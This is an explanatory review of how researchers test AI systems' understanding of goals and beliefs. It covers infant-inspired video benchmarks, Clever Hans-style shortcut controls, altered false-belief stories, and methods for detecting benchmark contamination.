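In one video version of Woodward's task, a shape moves eight times to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. In the expected ending, the shape goes to the same object in its new place. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the old place, where the other object now is. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so a system that only compares images should give it a lower surprise score than the expected one.

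The machines were small neural networks, not language models. The researchers trained them on thousands of similar videos to predict the next movement or the next frame, and used the largest prediction error in each ending in place of looking time. A network passed a test if its error was larger for the unexpected ending, which would happen half the time by chance. On the task with the swapped objects, the three networks passed 26%, 48% and 48% of the tests. The first had learned that the shape prefers a place. The other two usually predicted that it would go to the nearer object.

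The networks did much better when the shape had to take an efficient path, passing between 93% and 99.9% of the main tests. But a high score on another task was misleading. In that task, a shape fetched a key to remove a barrier around an object, and then went to the object. When the researchers took the barrier away, the networks passed about 99% of the tests by expecting the shape to go straight to the object. When the barrier blocked the object and the shape needed the key, they passed between 47% and 63%. They seem to have learned that shapes go straight to objects, a rule that works only when nothing is in the way.

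For *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed the videos to 11-month-olds over video calls, while the parents kept their eyes closed. The main experiment collected 288 sessions from 58 infants. The infants looked longer when the shape switched to the other object, though this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). They also looked longer at a needless detour. A smaller first experiment had found the same two effects. On the other four tasks, the infants' looking times did not differ reliably between the endings.

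These results make "performs like an infant" a poor target for a machine. Stojnić and colleagues measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern, and the distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. A hypothetical system that was never surprised came closer, at 0.14. The infants' preferences were weak on most of the tasks, so a system with no expectations resembled them more than one with strong but wrong expectations.

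The infants' failures are also hard to interpret. In the task with the key, they may not have understood what the key did, since earlier studies had used familiar tools or let infants try new ones first. Plain shapes remove the verbal clues, but also the faces, hands and familiar objects that help infants recognize what an agent is doing.

### More agents, and pairs of tasks that expose a rule

Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) extended this approach with eight new tasks in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. They tested a Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, but trained it only to predict video frames. It passed 74% of the tests in the original task with the swapped objects, much better than the earlier networks.

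One pair of new tasks tested whether the network could predict where a shape would look for an object that another shape had moved. The first shape should look in the new place if it had watched the move and in the old place if it had been away. The network passed 97.5% of the tests in which the shape had watched and 2.4% of those in which it had been away. It predicted that the shape would go to the object's actual location, whatever the shape had seen. A report that included only the first task would have hidden this failure.

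Another pair of tasks tested whether the network distinguished agents from objects. In one task, a shape started moving by itself and repeatedly ended up at the same target. In the other, a rotating spinner knocked the shape into the target. Only the first shape should seem to have a goal. The network passed 41% and 54% of these tests, so it showed no sign of distinguishing the two.

The network scored 61% and 58% on the tasks about helping and hindering, slightly better than chance. The correct answer was that a shape would approach one that had helped it and avoid one that had hindered it. The researchers based this partly on studies of which puppet infants prefer, including the 2007 hill experiment. Those studies give the answer key limited support, because an infant may prefer one puppet without expecting the climber to prefer it too.

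Li, Yasuda and colleagues also compared results on the original benchmark with those of a program based on inverse planning, which had scored between 95% and 99.7% on every task. That program received the type and position of every shape, along with built-in assumptions about how agents behave, whereas the Transformer had to find the shapes in the raw images. A written scene gives a language model a similar advantage, because a phrase such as "the woman" already identifies the agent. Success with text therefore doesn't show that a model could find the agent in a video.

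### Photographs and questions

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, tested 37 of them on IntentBench, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions about what people in single images intend. Every model scored above the 25% or so expected from guessing, larger models tended to score higher, and GPT-4o came close to the human score. On a second set, which asked what a doll would see from its position, no model scored above chance.

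IntentBench is part of a larger benchmark described in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024). On its questions about intention, GPT-4o scored 85% and OpenAI's o1 scored 88%, compared with 82% for people. On questions about seeing things from another position, GPT-4o scored 43% and people scored 92%.

The models may just be naming the usual goal, such as throwing away a used cup when there is a bin in the photograph. Gao and colleagues accept that people can often recognize intentions from such associations, and that everyday photographs may resemble the models' training images more than a picture of a doll facing a row of cans does. A single image also can't show an attempt followed by its failure. It might show the cup halfway to the shelf or already in the bin, but a viewer who sees only one moment can't compare what the person did with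 what happened.

The human score on IntentBench is also a weak standard for comparison. The researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants answered correctly and tested it on new ones. This is a sensible way to remove confusing questions, but it guarantees that people will do well.

Li, Gao and colleagues altered the images for 45 questions from the larger benchmark so that the same questions had the opposite answers. Most models beat chance on both the original and altered versions, but some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered ones. This shows that a model can score well on ordinary images without using the part of the image that determines the answer. It doesn't show that GPT-4o used a shortcut for intentions in particular, because the 45 questions cover several abilities.

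The wording around a picture can also give the model hints. Li, Gao and colleagues tried ten additions to the prompt, and most didn't help. The best was a short explanation of the concept being tested, which raised accuracy by more than six percentage points. A tester who introduces a picture with "this question is about understanding what people want" may be doing part of the task for the model.

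### When a model misreads the picture

A model given pictures may fail because it doesn't see the scene correctly, a problem that text mostly avoids. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of a red character trying to reach a star and a blue one pushing or pulling boxes, and asked whether the blue character was helping or hindering. A person's answers closely followed the average of other people's, with a coefficient of 0.93, where 0 means no relationship. The best model reached 0.19. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got −0.25, which means its answers tended slightly to be the opposite of people's.

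Schulze Buschoff and colleagues first asked each model how many boxes were in the picture. The models made mistakes even though there were never more than three. A model that can't count the boxes can't reliably say whether someone has put a box in the way, even if it understands what hindering is. The researchers conclude that poor vision partly explains the weak results. They also limited GPT-4V, another of the models, to a one-token answer in this task, so it couldn't reason about the scene first.

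Newer models interpret images better than older ones, but not always well enough for a children's task presented in pictures. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better than other models on the benchmark that includes IntentBench, but still did worse than people at working out how a scene looks from another position. *BabyVision* (2026) tested current models on 388 questions about basic visual abilities that people develop early in life, and found that the models did substantially worse than people.

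Tan and colleagues compared newer models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and arithmetic, but all of them scored close to chance when they had to tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. This weakness matters for a goal task whose answer depends on which way a hand is turned or which side of a barrier is open.

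Their study also included stories about what people believe and feel. Psychologists usually give children such stories as picture books, but most versions for language models leave the pictures out. On these questions, larger models made errors more like those of more able children, while the smallest models' errors were more like those of less able children. Patterns of errors are a better basis for comparing models with children than a single score, but these questions were about beliefs and emotions and didn't test failed attempts.

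### Inferring goals from animations

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of goal inference from moving images. The study showed 100 animations to people and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the animations, two shapes moved themselves or pushed circles around a space with walls and coloured corners. The viewer chose each shape's goal from a list of 36, such as getting the blue circle to the red corner. People were right 78% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

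Gemini did worse than people, and the correlation between its answers and theirs was below 0.6, compared with 0.82 for an inverse planning program that simulated the physics of the scene. Gemini did particularly badly when both shapes wanted the same circle in different corners. These scenes are the most useful for testing goal understanding, because at most one shape can succeed, so at least one goal must differ from the outcome. They also have the most complicated pushing and pulling. The inverse planning program got 59% of the goals right in these scenes, and people got 76%.

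Ying and colleagues think Gemini failed partly because it doesn't understand the physics well enough. That is plausible, but Gemini also had a different task from the people. The people went through a tutorial and a quiz about how the shapes move, then picked one goal for each shape. Gemini got a written explanation and had to list exactly ten goals for each shape, in a fixed format, with probabilities adding up to 1. The explanation also helped Gemini by describing the shapes as "creatures" and supplying every possible goal, so it didn't have to work out that the trapezoids were agents, as an infant would.

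A tester who has both a film and a neutral description of the same scene can use one to interpret failures on the other. If a model answers that Ana wanted the shelf when given the description of her lifting the cup, but answers "the bin" when given the film, it can probably infer the goal and is having trouble with the film. If it also fails with the description, despite correctly reporting how Ana moved and where the cup landed, trouble processing the film is no longer a good explanation.

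## Control conditions that rule out shortcuts

Even if a neutral description doesn't give away the goal, a model may answer correctly by using a shortcut, a feature of the test items that yields the right answer without the ability being tested. The best-known example in psychology is the horse Clever Hans, and testers can still learn from how Oskar Pfungst discovered the shortcut Hans used.

### How Pfungst found the cue

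In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst tested the horse Hans on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions whose answers nobody present knew. When experimenters showed Hans a card with a number on it, he tapped the right number on 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and on 8% of 49 trials if nobody did. In another test, Hans's owner, von Osten, whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing both numbers.

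Hans clearly needed help from the questioner. To find out how that help reached him, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner first stood where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans was right on 6% of trials when he certainly couldn't see the questioner and on 89% when he could. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

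Smaller blinders had given a misleading result. Hans strained to see around them, and on 39 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those right, compared with 24% of the 25 trials on which he certainly couldn't see the questioner. Von Osten counted all 64 as trials without sight, which gives a score of about 53% and would suggest that Hans could often answer without seeing anyone. A control that removes a cue on only some trials can therefore make a shortcut look like an ability.

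Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without realizing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that questioners could stop Hans by moving their heads even with their backs to him, although popular accounts, including *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describe the cue as a facial expression.

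The most convincing evidence came when Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but didn't move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. He got similar results in 26 such trials. Hans gave the exact wrong answers the cue predicted, which shows he was following it, whereas doing badly without a cue might only have meant he was confused.

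### Shortcuts in a written goal test

A tester can do the same with text by changing an item so that a suspected shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer. The table lists five shortcuts to check for in a goal test. In most of the examples, Ana lifts a cup to the height of the shelf and drops it, so the right answer is "the shelf".

| Shortcut | How it can produce the right answer | Matched item on which it gives the wrong answer |
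|---|---|---|
| Naming the usual outcome | Ana has a china cup, which people usually put on a shelf | Ana has a used paper cup |
| Looking for a goal verb | The text says that Ana "wants" the cup on the shelf | The text describes only Ana's movements, and adds that Ben wants the bin emptied |
| Naming the last object mentioned | The story ends with a sentence about the shelf | The same story ends with a sentence about the bin |
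| Choosing by answer position | "The shelf" is always the first option | "The bin" is the first option |
| Sympathizing with the agent | Putting a cup away is a considerate thing to do | Ana's goal is unkind |

A model can correctly answer a question about a character's belief by guessing the usual outcome. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. If Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer.

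Testing whether a model simply prefers the kindest explanation requires a different scene. Suppose Ben has left his papers on the edge of the sink. Ana tilts a full cup of coffee over them, Ben snatches them away, Ana swings the cup after them, and the coffee runs down the drain. A model with this preference will answer that Ana was emptying the cup rather than trying to pour coffee on the papers. Chatbots may have this preference because the people who judge their answers during training may like charitable ones.

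It is better to vary the shortcuts independently than to write a single item on which every shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a model fails that single item, the tester can't tell which shortcut misled it, and if the model passes, it may simply have chosen the more surprising option. Each of the four shortcuts that fit the cup scene can help or mislead, which makes 16 versions, or 32 if Ana reaches across to the bin in half of them.

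Scoring the versions in pairs also helps. Suppose two versions are identical except that Ana reaches up in one and across in the other. A model that always names the usual place gets one of the two right, so it scores 50% if the tester scores each answer separately. If the tester gives credit only when both answers are right, this model scores 0%, while a model that guesses at random scores 25%.

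### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes 100 scenes, each with a usual and an unusual goal, such as putting a used paper cup in the bin (usual) or on the shelf (unusual). In the first version of each scene, a person tries and fails to achieve the usual goal, and in the second, they try and fail to achieve the unusual one. The third version, the control, describes the same person and objects but no attempt. The cup lands on the floor after both attempts, so the outcome doesn't favour either answer. In all three versions, the model chooses between the same two goals.

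| Pattern of results | Correct when the goal is usual | Correct when the goal is unusual | Names the usual goal when there is no attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's results | 96% | 58% | 90% |
| Expected from script knowledge alone | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Would support goal inference | 95% | 92% | 90% |

In the scenes with usual goals, the model names the goal 96% of the time when someone tries and fails to reach it, and 90% of the time when nobody attempts anything. Script knowledge (knowing what people usually do in a situation) is therefore enough to score 90% on these items. Describing the attempt adds only six points, which could be due to chance with 100 scenes. A tester who had written only these scenes would have reported that the model understands failed attempts 96% of the time.

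The sentences describing the attempt clearly affect the model's answer. With them, it names the unusual goal 58% of the time, compared with about 10% in the control. The 10% is a better baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers, because it is roughly how often the model would name the unusual goal if it ignored the attempt. Even so, the model gets 42 of the 100 unusual goals wrong, which is too many to say that it reliably infers goals.

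Even the rise from 10% to 58% might not come from inferring goals. Describing Ana lifting the cup level with the shelf makes the shelf prominent in the text, and the model may name whichever place is prominent. A second control could test this by having Ana hold the cup up beside the shelf to look for a crack. If the model answers "the shelf" about as often in this version, prominence is the better explanation. Meltzoff's study included a similar comparison, in which an adult handled the toy without trying to pull it apart.

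We would have strong evidence of goal inference if the model scored high on both kinds of goal, such as 95% and 92%, and chose the unusual goal only about 10% of the time in the second control. The 90% in the first control wouldn't count against the model, because the usual goal is the best guess before anyone has acted, and most people would probably guess it too.

The first control also shows how clear the attempt needs to be. If we treat the 90% as the model's prior for the bin, the earlier inverse planning formula gives the shelf a probability of only 45% after one reach, but 86% after two. The tester should therefore have the person try more than once, and use the same number of attempts for usual and unusual goals.

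### Small changes to false-belief stories

Most researchers who have tested language models with controls like these have studied beliefs rather than goals. In a false-belief test, the model has to identify what a character thinks is true, often after reading what the character wants. These results show how shortcuts can produce high scores, but they don't measure goal understanding.

Theory-of-mind tests commonly use two kinds of story. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box. John should still think the cat is in the basket. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. After Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass such tests, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the stories so that the character should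 no longer hold the false belief.

| Story | Change | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room | 97% |
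| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last change is especially informative because a model doesn't need to know about labels or transparent plastic to answer correctly. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. A model that has learned only that characters in these stories look in the wrong place will answer incorrectly, as GPT-3.5 did.

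GPT-3.5 didn't fail every version of the task. When the bag was transparent and the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it gave popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. Ullman had originally reported an error here too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. The extra space made chocolate the more likely answer, even though it doesn't change what Sam can see.

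Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it has mastered 99% of multiplication. It probably memorized the small ones. The argument is good if the failed item requires only the ability being tested. It is weaker for the transparent bag, because a model could understand beliefs and still not work out what Sam can see.

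Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, made a larger set of stories with the same kinds of changes. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those changes, respectively. GPT-4 consistently gave the answer that would have been right in the original story, much as Hans tapped 20 when Pfungst stayed bent forward, whereas a confused model would be right some of the time.

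GPT-4 did better when someone had told the character about the move (83.3%) and when the question was about the person who moved the object (68.8%). All the categories together had only 73 moved-object examples, so these intermediate scores are rough.

Kosinski's original stories all involved false beliefs, so a model could pass the popcorn stories by always naming whatever was on the label. Shapira and colleagues added versions with correct labels, and most of the newer models got them right. But the correct answer in these versions was usually the last object mentioned, so a model could still pass by naming that object.

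Shapira and colleagues suggest that models may fail the altered stories because people rarely write about obvious things. People have little reason to write a story in which someone looks at a transparent box and sees what is in it, so a model trained on human writing may predict something more surprising. This could also affect goal tests, since a story in which someone tries to do the usual thing and succeeds is equally unsurprising.

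Altered stories can also introduce new cues. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive contains audio files, but its label "confusingly" names video files. The engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues point out that "confusingly" may lead readers to expect a confused character. A model that fails this item may therefore have been misled by that word.

### Building stories from a template

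Testers who edit stories by hand can easily change more than they intended. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by building its test, BigToM, from templates. Each template has separate slots for what a character wants, does, sees and believes, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, and the researchers combined the sentences from each into 25 conditions, making 5,000 items.

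In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Another control replaces the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. If a model changes its answer about the milk when the musician starts playing, it is responding to any event, whether or not the event affects the milk.

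Gandhi and colleagues gave a model credit for a false-belief story only if it also passed the matching story in which Noor saw the swap. Otherwise, a model that missed the swap could get credit for answering that Noor believes the jug contains oat milk. When the prompt included no worked examples and didn't state the character's initial belief, GPT-4 passed 97% of these pairs if it had to infer what the character believed from what she saw, and 79% if it had to predict what she would do.

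GPT-4 passed only 40% of the pairs when it had to infer a character's belief from her actions. People also found these stories difficult, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. This is the part of BigToM most like a goal test, because both require reasoning backwards from an action. A tester who looked only at the 97% score would have missed this weakness.

Gandhi and colleagues think GPT-4 failed the transparent-container tasks because it had trouble working out what people can see through transparent objects, not because it failed to understand beliefs. They report that explicitly stating what people can see reduced the errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the added sentence also draws attention to the detail that makes the usual answer wrong. Adding a similar sentence about an opaque container would help show whether the model used the information or just responded to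 the hint.

Each BigToM story includes a sentence stating what the character wants, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can infer goals. A tester could adapt the stories by removing that sentence, adding a failed attempt at the goal, and changing only the movements that reveal the goal between versions.

### How far language statistics go

A model may also learn from ordinary text which words tend to appear in stories about mistaken people. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's performance such patterns could explain. They used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Each of 12 stories had 16 versions, which varied whether the character saw the object move, which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence described what the character "thinks"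 or where the character looks. Every version mentioned both locations twice.

With the order of mention balanced this way, 14 of the 41 models gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average model scored 56.4%. Larger models generally did better. Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities could fully account for people's answers. Even after they took a model's probabilities into account, whether the character had seen the move still helped predict those answers.

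This result shows that text alone can teach a model something about tracking beliefs, but it doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do. The study left out the strongest commercial models. It also measured the probability of the next words, so the models had no chance to reason before answering.

Both people and models were also more likely to choose the object's old location when the final sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" may suggest that John is wrong. In a goal test, "trying to" could have a similar effect, because people often say that someone tried to do something when the attempt failed. A model asked what Ana was "trying to do" might rule out the actual outcome as her goal without considering how she moved. If the test also asked this question about scenes in which Ana succeeds, that shortcut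 would give the wrong answer there.

### Reasoning models and the failures that remain

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them to do this with rewards for correct answers. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

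Of the seven changes for which the study reports scores, Claude got full marks on five with reasoning on and only one with reasoning off. The reasoning models also did well on the transparent container with a misleading label, which GPT-3.5 had gotten wrong. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already reach. Claude's improvement fits this conclusion, but there was only one new story for each change, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

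Two old failures persisted, both in stories about moved objects. Every model scored zero when the object was on the containers instead of in them. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got zero. In the summary of its reasoning on one of these stories, Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and never considered that the object was in plain view.

The wording of the new stories makes these failures less convincing, though. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase before Adu comes back into the room. In Ullman's version the character then looks around, but the new story leaves this out. Adu may not have noticed the flower yet, so "the chest" is a defensible answer. The new story about transparent containers doesn't mention looking around either. Researchers who repeat the test on the stronger models that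 have since replaced these should fix the wording first.

De Haan and colleagues also include results from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which show why true-belief controls still matter. With more reasoning, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs, so its average stayed at 64%. The model had become much more likely to answer that the character was mistaken. The average alone would hide this change, and the false-belief score alone would make it look as if the model had nearly solved the task. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, improved on true beliefs with more reasoning.

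Kim and colleagues also tested models on beliefs and goals using questions about people in their homes. With the most reasoning, o1 answered 95.1% of the belief questions correctly but only 59.2% of the goal questions. All the other models did worse on goals too. The researchers had replaced the names of objects and places with letters, so the models couldn't work out a goal from where people usually put things. But the goal questions may also just have been harder.

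## Contamination: has the model already read the test?

Control conditions can show that a model is answering from a cue in the wording, but not that its training data included the item, its controls and the right answers. Researchers publish their test items so that others can check their work, and textbooks and later papers repeat the famous ones. The classic tasks therefore probably appear many times in a large language model's training data.

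### Three kinds of exposure

A model may have seen the test item itself, such as Meltzoff's dumbbell task, and simply remember the answer.

A model may also know the paradigm, meaning how a type of experiment usually runs and ends. Anyone who has read about a few failed-attempt studies knows that when someone fails three times, the right answer is the outcome they never reached. That rule still works when the test uses a new toy and a new name.

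Developers may also have trained the model on similar tests after it had learned to predict text. They might do this to raise a benchmark score, or because question writers borrowed from psychology. A model can then have been trained on many questions of the same type without having seen the one in the test.

| Exposure | Remedies that reach it | Remedies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | New or private items; searching the training text | Running the same item more often |
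| The paradigm | Altered items on which the usual ending is wrong; a model trained on text that never mentions the paradigm | New names and objects; new items with the same plot |
| Later training on similar tests | Comparing the model before and after that training; a type of task that nobody has made into a benchmark | Private items of a familiar type; searching only the original training text |

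### Changing the names

Kosoy and colleagues had direct evidence of contamination, because LaMDA cited earlier papers in its responses during their pilot work. One of their tasks came from experiments in which children work out which objects, called "blickets", set off a machine. The psychologists who designed those experiments made up the word so that no child could have heard it before. It has since become common in developmental psychology, so LaMDA had plenty of opportunity to learn it.

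Kosoy and colleagues replaced "blicket" with "zerpda" and turned the Sally-Anne task, a well-known false-belief test, into the Rose-Eliza task. They also changed other names, objects and colours. When they asked which objects were zerpdas, LaMDA's confident answer was a bright blue wig. The new word may have made the task harder, but this was fair because "blicket" was just as new to the children.

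Renaming the characters stops a model from matching the exact words of a published item. But Rose still puts something away and leaves, and Eliza still moves it, so a model that has learned this plot can use it to answer without the original names.

### Writing new items

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) went further and had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. Half involved a container with a misleading label, like the bag of popcorn, and half an object that someone moves, like the cat. The assistant wrote the original stories in August 2021, and the models were trained on data collected before September 2021, so the models are very unlikely to have seen the stories.

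Each task had eight versions: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed form of each. The reversed forms swapped the label with the contents, or one location with the other. For each version, the model answered one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it passed the task only if it got all 16 answers right. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks: 90% of those with labels and 60% of those with moved objects. Kosinski compares this with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, although those children didn't have to meet such a strict standard.

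An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study. That fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% when he added true-belief controls. Stricter scoring could explain the second drop by itself, because adding the controls also raised the number of questions per task from 4 to 16. If a model's mistakes are scattered at random and it gets all 4 questions right 60% of the time, it will get all 16 right only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the model had been assuming every character is mistaken. Separate scores for false-belief and true-belief stories would show whether the controls were especially hard for the model.

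Kosinski argues that even a model that remembered similar tasks would need something like theory of mind to adapt those answers to the controls and reversed stories. This is a good reply to the claim that the model was reciting, but it is less convincing against paradigm familiarity, because discussions of these experiments also explain the controls. A model could have learned from them the rule that characters who don't see the object being moved are wrong about where it is, and characters who do see it are right.

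Kosinski put the new stories online, as good scientific practice requires, so testers can't assume that a current model wasn't trained on them.

### Generating items by program

A program can produce new items whenever a tester needs them. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built one that writes stories about people moving between rooms. The researchers fix the few events that matter, such as Bob last seeing Alice in a particular room, and the program fills in the rest at random. They searched C4, a large collection of web text often used for training, for five-word sequences from their main false-belief stories and found none.

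GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on the standard Sally-Anne story, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Getachew and Saparov conclude that the Sally-Anne story is no longer a good test, which is reasonable for these models. But the random stories may also be harder to follow, since their characters wander between rooms for no apparent reason. Twelve students averaged 96% on generated stories, which suggests that people find them easy. The students didn't take the Sally-Anne test, though, so we can't tell from their score how much harder the random stories are.

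The program also produced stories about characters' goals. In a comparison of several kinds of generated story, every model did worst on the goal stories. This is one reason not to assume that a model's results on false beliefs carry over to goals.

Generated items can also contain patterns a model could exploit. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), researchers introduced ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief questions, after finding such patterns in earlier sets. ToMi has been public since 2019. Developers can also use an item generator to make training material, and a model trained on thousands of its stories will have practised the test even if every test story is new.

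A tester who keeps the items unpublished still has to send them to the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the items, and the tester has to rely on its promise not to train on them.

### Comparing old items with new ones

A tester can estimate the effect of contamination by giving the model a set of published items and a matched set of new ones. Suppose a model gets 38 of 40 published items right and 30 of 40 new ones. The scores are 0.95 and 0.75, so the gap is 0.20. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary with different samples of items, is

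√(0.95 × 0.05 / 40 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.077

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from about 0.05 to 0.35. The model is probably worse on the new items, but the difference could be small or very large.

People have to take both sets too, because the new items may be harder. If people score 95% on the published items and 80% on the new ones, their gap is 0.15, so contamination can explain only the remaining 0.05 of the model's gap. The participants shouldn't have studied developmental psychology, since someone who remembers Sally and Anne from a lecture has the same advantage as the model.

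The human gap is also an estimate. If it is as uncertain as the model's, the interval for the difference between the two gaps extends about 0.21 either way. Even if people did equally well on both sets, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.41, so the tester couldn't rule out that contamination made no difference. With 160 items in each set and the same scores, the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.31.

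A gap of zero suggests that remembering particular items didn't help the model, but it doesn't rule out paradigm familiarity, which raises the scores on both sets. For example, if every item in both sets describes someone who fails three times, a model can get them all right by naming the thing that didn't happen.

### Familiarity that survives new content

Some experiments with adult psychology tests vary the content separately from the model's knowledge of the paradigm. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave models classic experiments either in textbook form or with invented content. In half the runs, the prompt named the experiment.

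In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of participants go along with them. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was given a version that didn't name the experiment, it never went along with the group. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time with lines and 39% of the time with invented strings of symbols, sometimes after first stating the correct answer. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt.

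Another experiment tested framing, the tendency to prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The same OpenAI model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment. The effect was then 0.62 with the textbook story about a disease and 0.79 with an invented story, on a scale where 0 means no effect. If the model had been recalling the textbook numbers, the effect should have been larger with the textbook story. Bose suggests the model may instead have learned how a framing experiment is supposed to turn out and applied that to the new story.

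The evidence for this is limited, because the framing experiment used one model and one story of each kind. The name may also have worked as an instruction, since a model might treat the phrase "conformity experiment" as a request to conform. Giving the model the wrong name for an experiment would help to separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried that. A tester could still use the same design for a goal task. If a model does better when the prompt mentions Meltzoff's failed-attempt study, it has information about the paradigm that helps it answer. An unchanged score wouldn't rule this out, because the model may have recognized the study without the mention.

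Models can also recognize what a personality questionnaire item measures, even though they often can't recall its exact words. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song et al., 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires. The models could supply an item's missing keyword only 39% of the time, but scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying which trait or value an item measured. GPT-5 could also choose answers that produced almost any score the researchers asked for.

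Not all of this is contamination, since anyone who knows what "talkative" means can link it to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. But all of this shows why rewording has limited effect. A model can infer what a question is meant to measure from its content, so it can tell that a story about a man pulling at an unfamiliar toy is about what he wants.

### Looking for traces of the test

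Several statistical methods are designed to detect whether a model has trained on a given text. One compares how well the model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text that it can't have seen. Another checks whether showing the model a sample item makes it more confident about the next one, which usually happens when the material is new.

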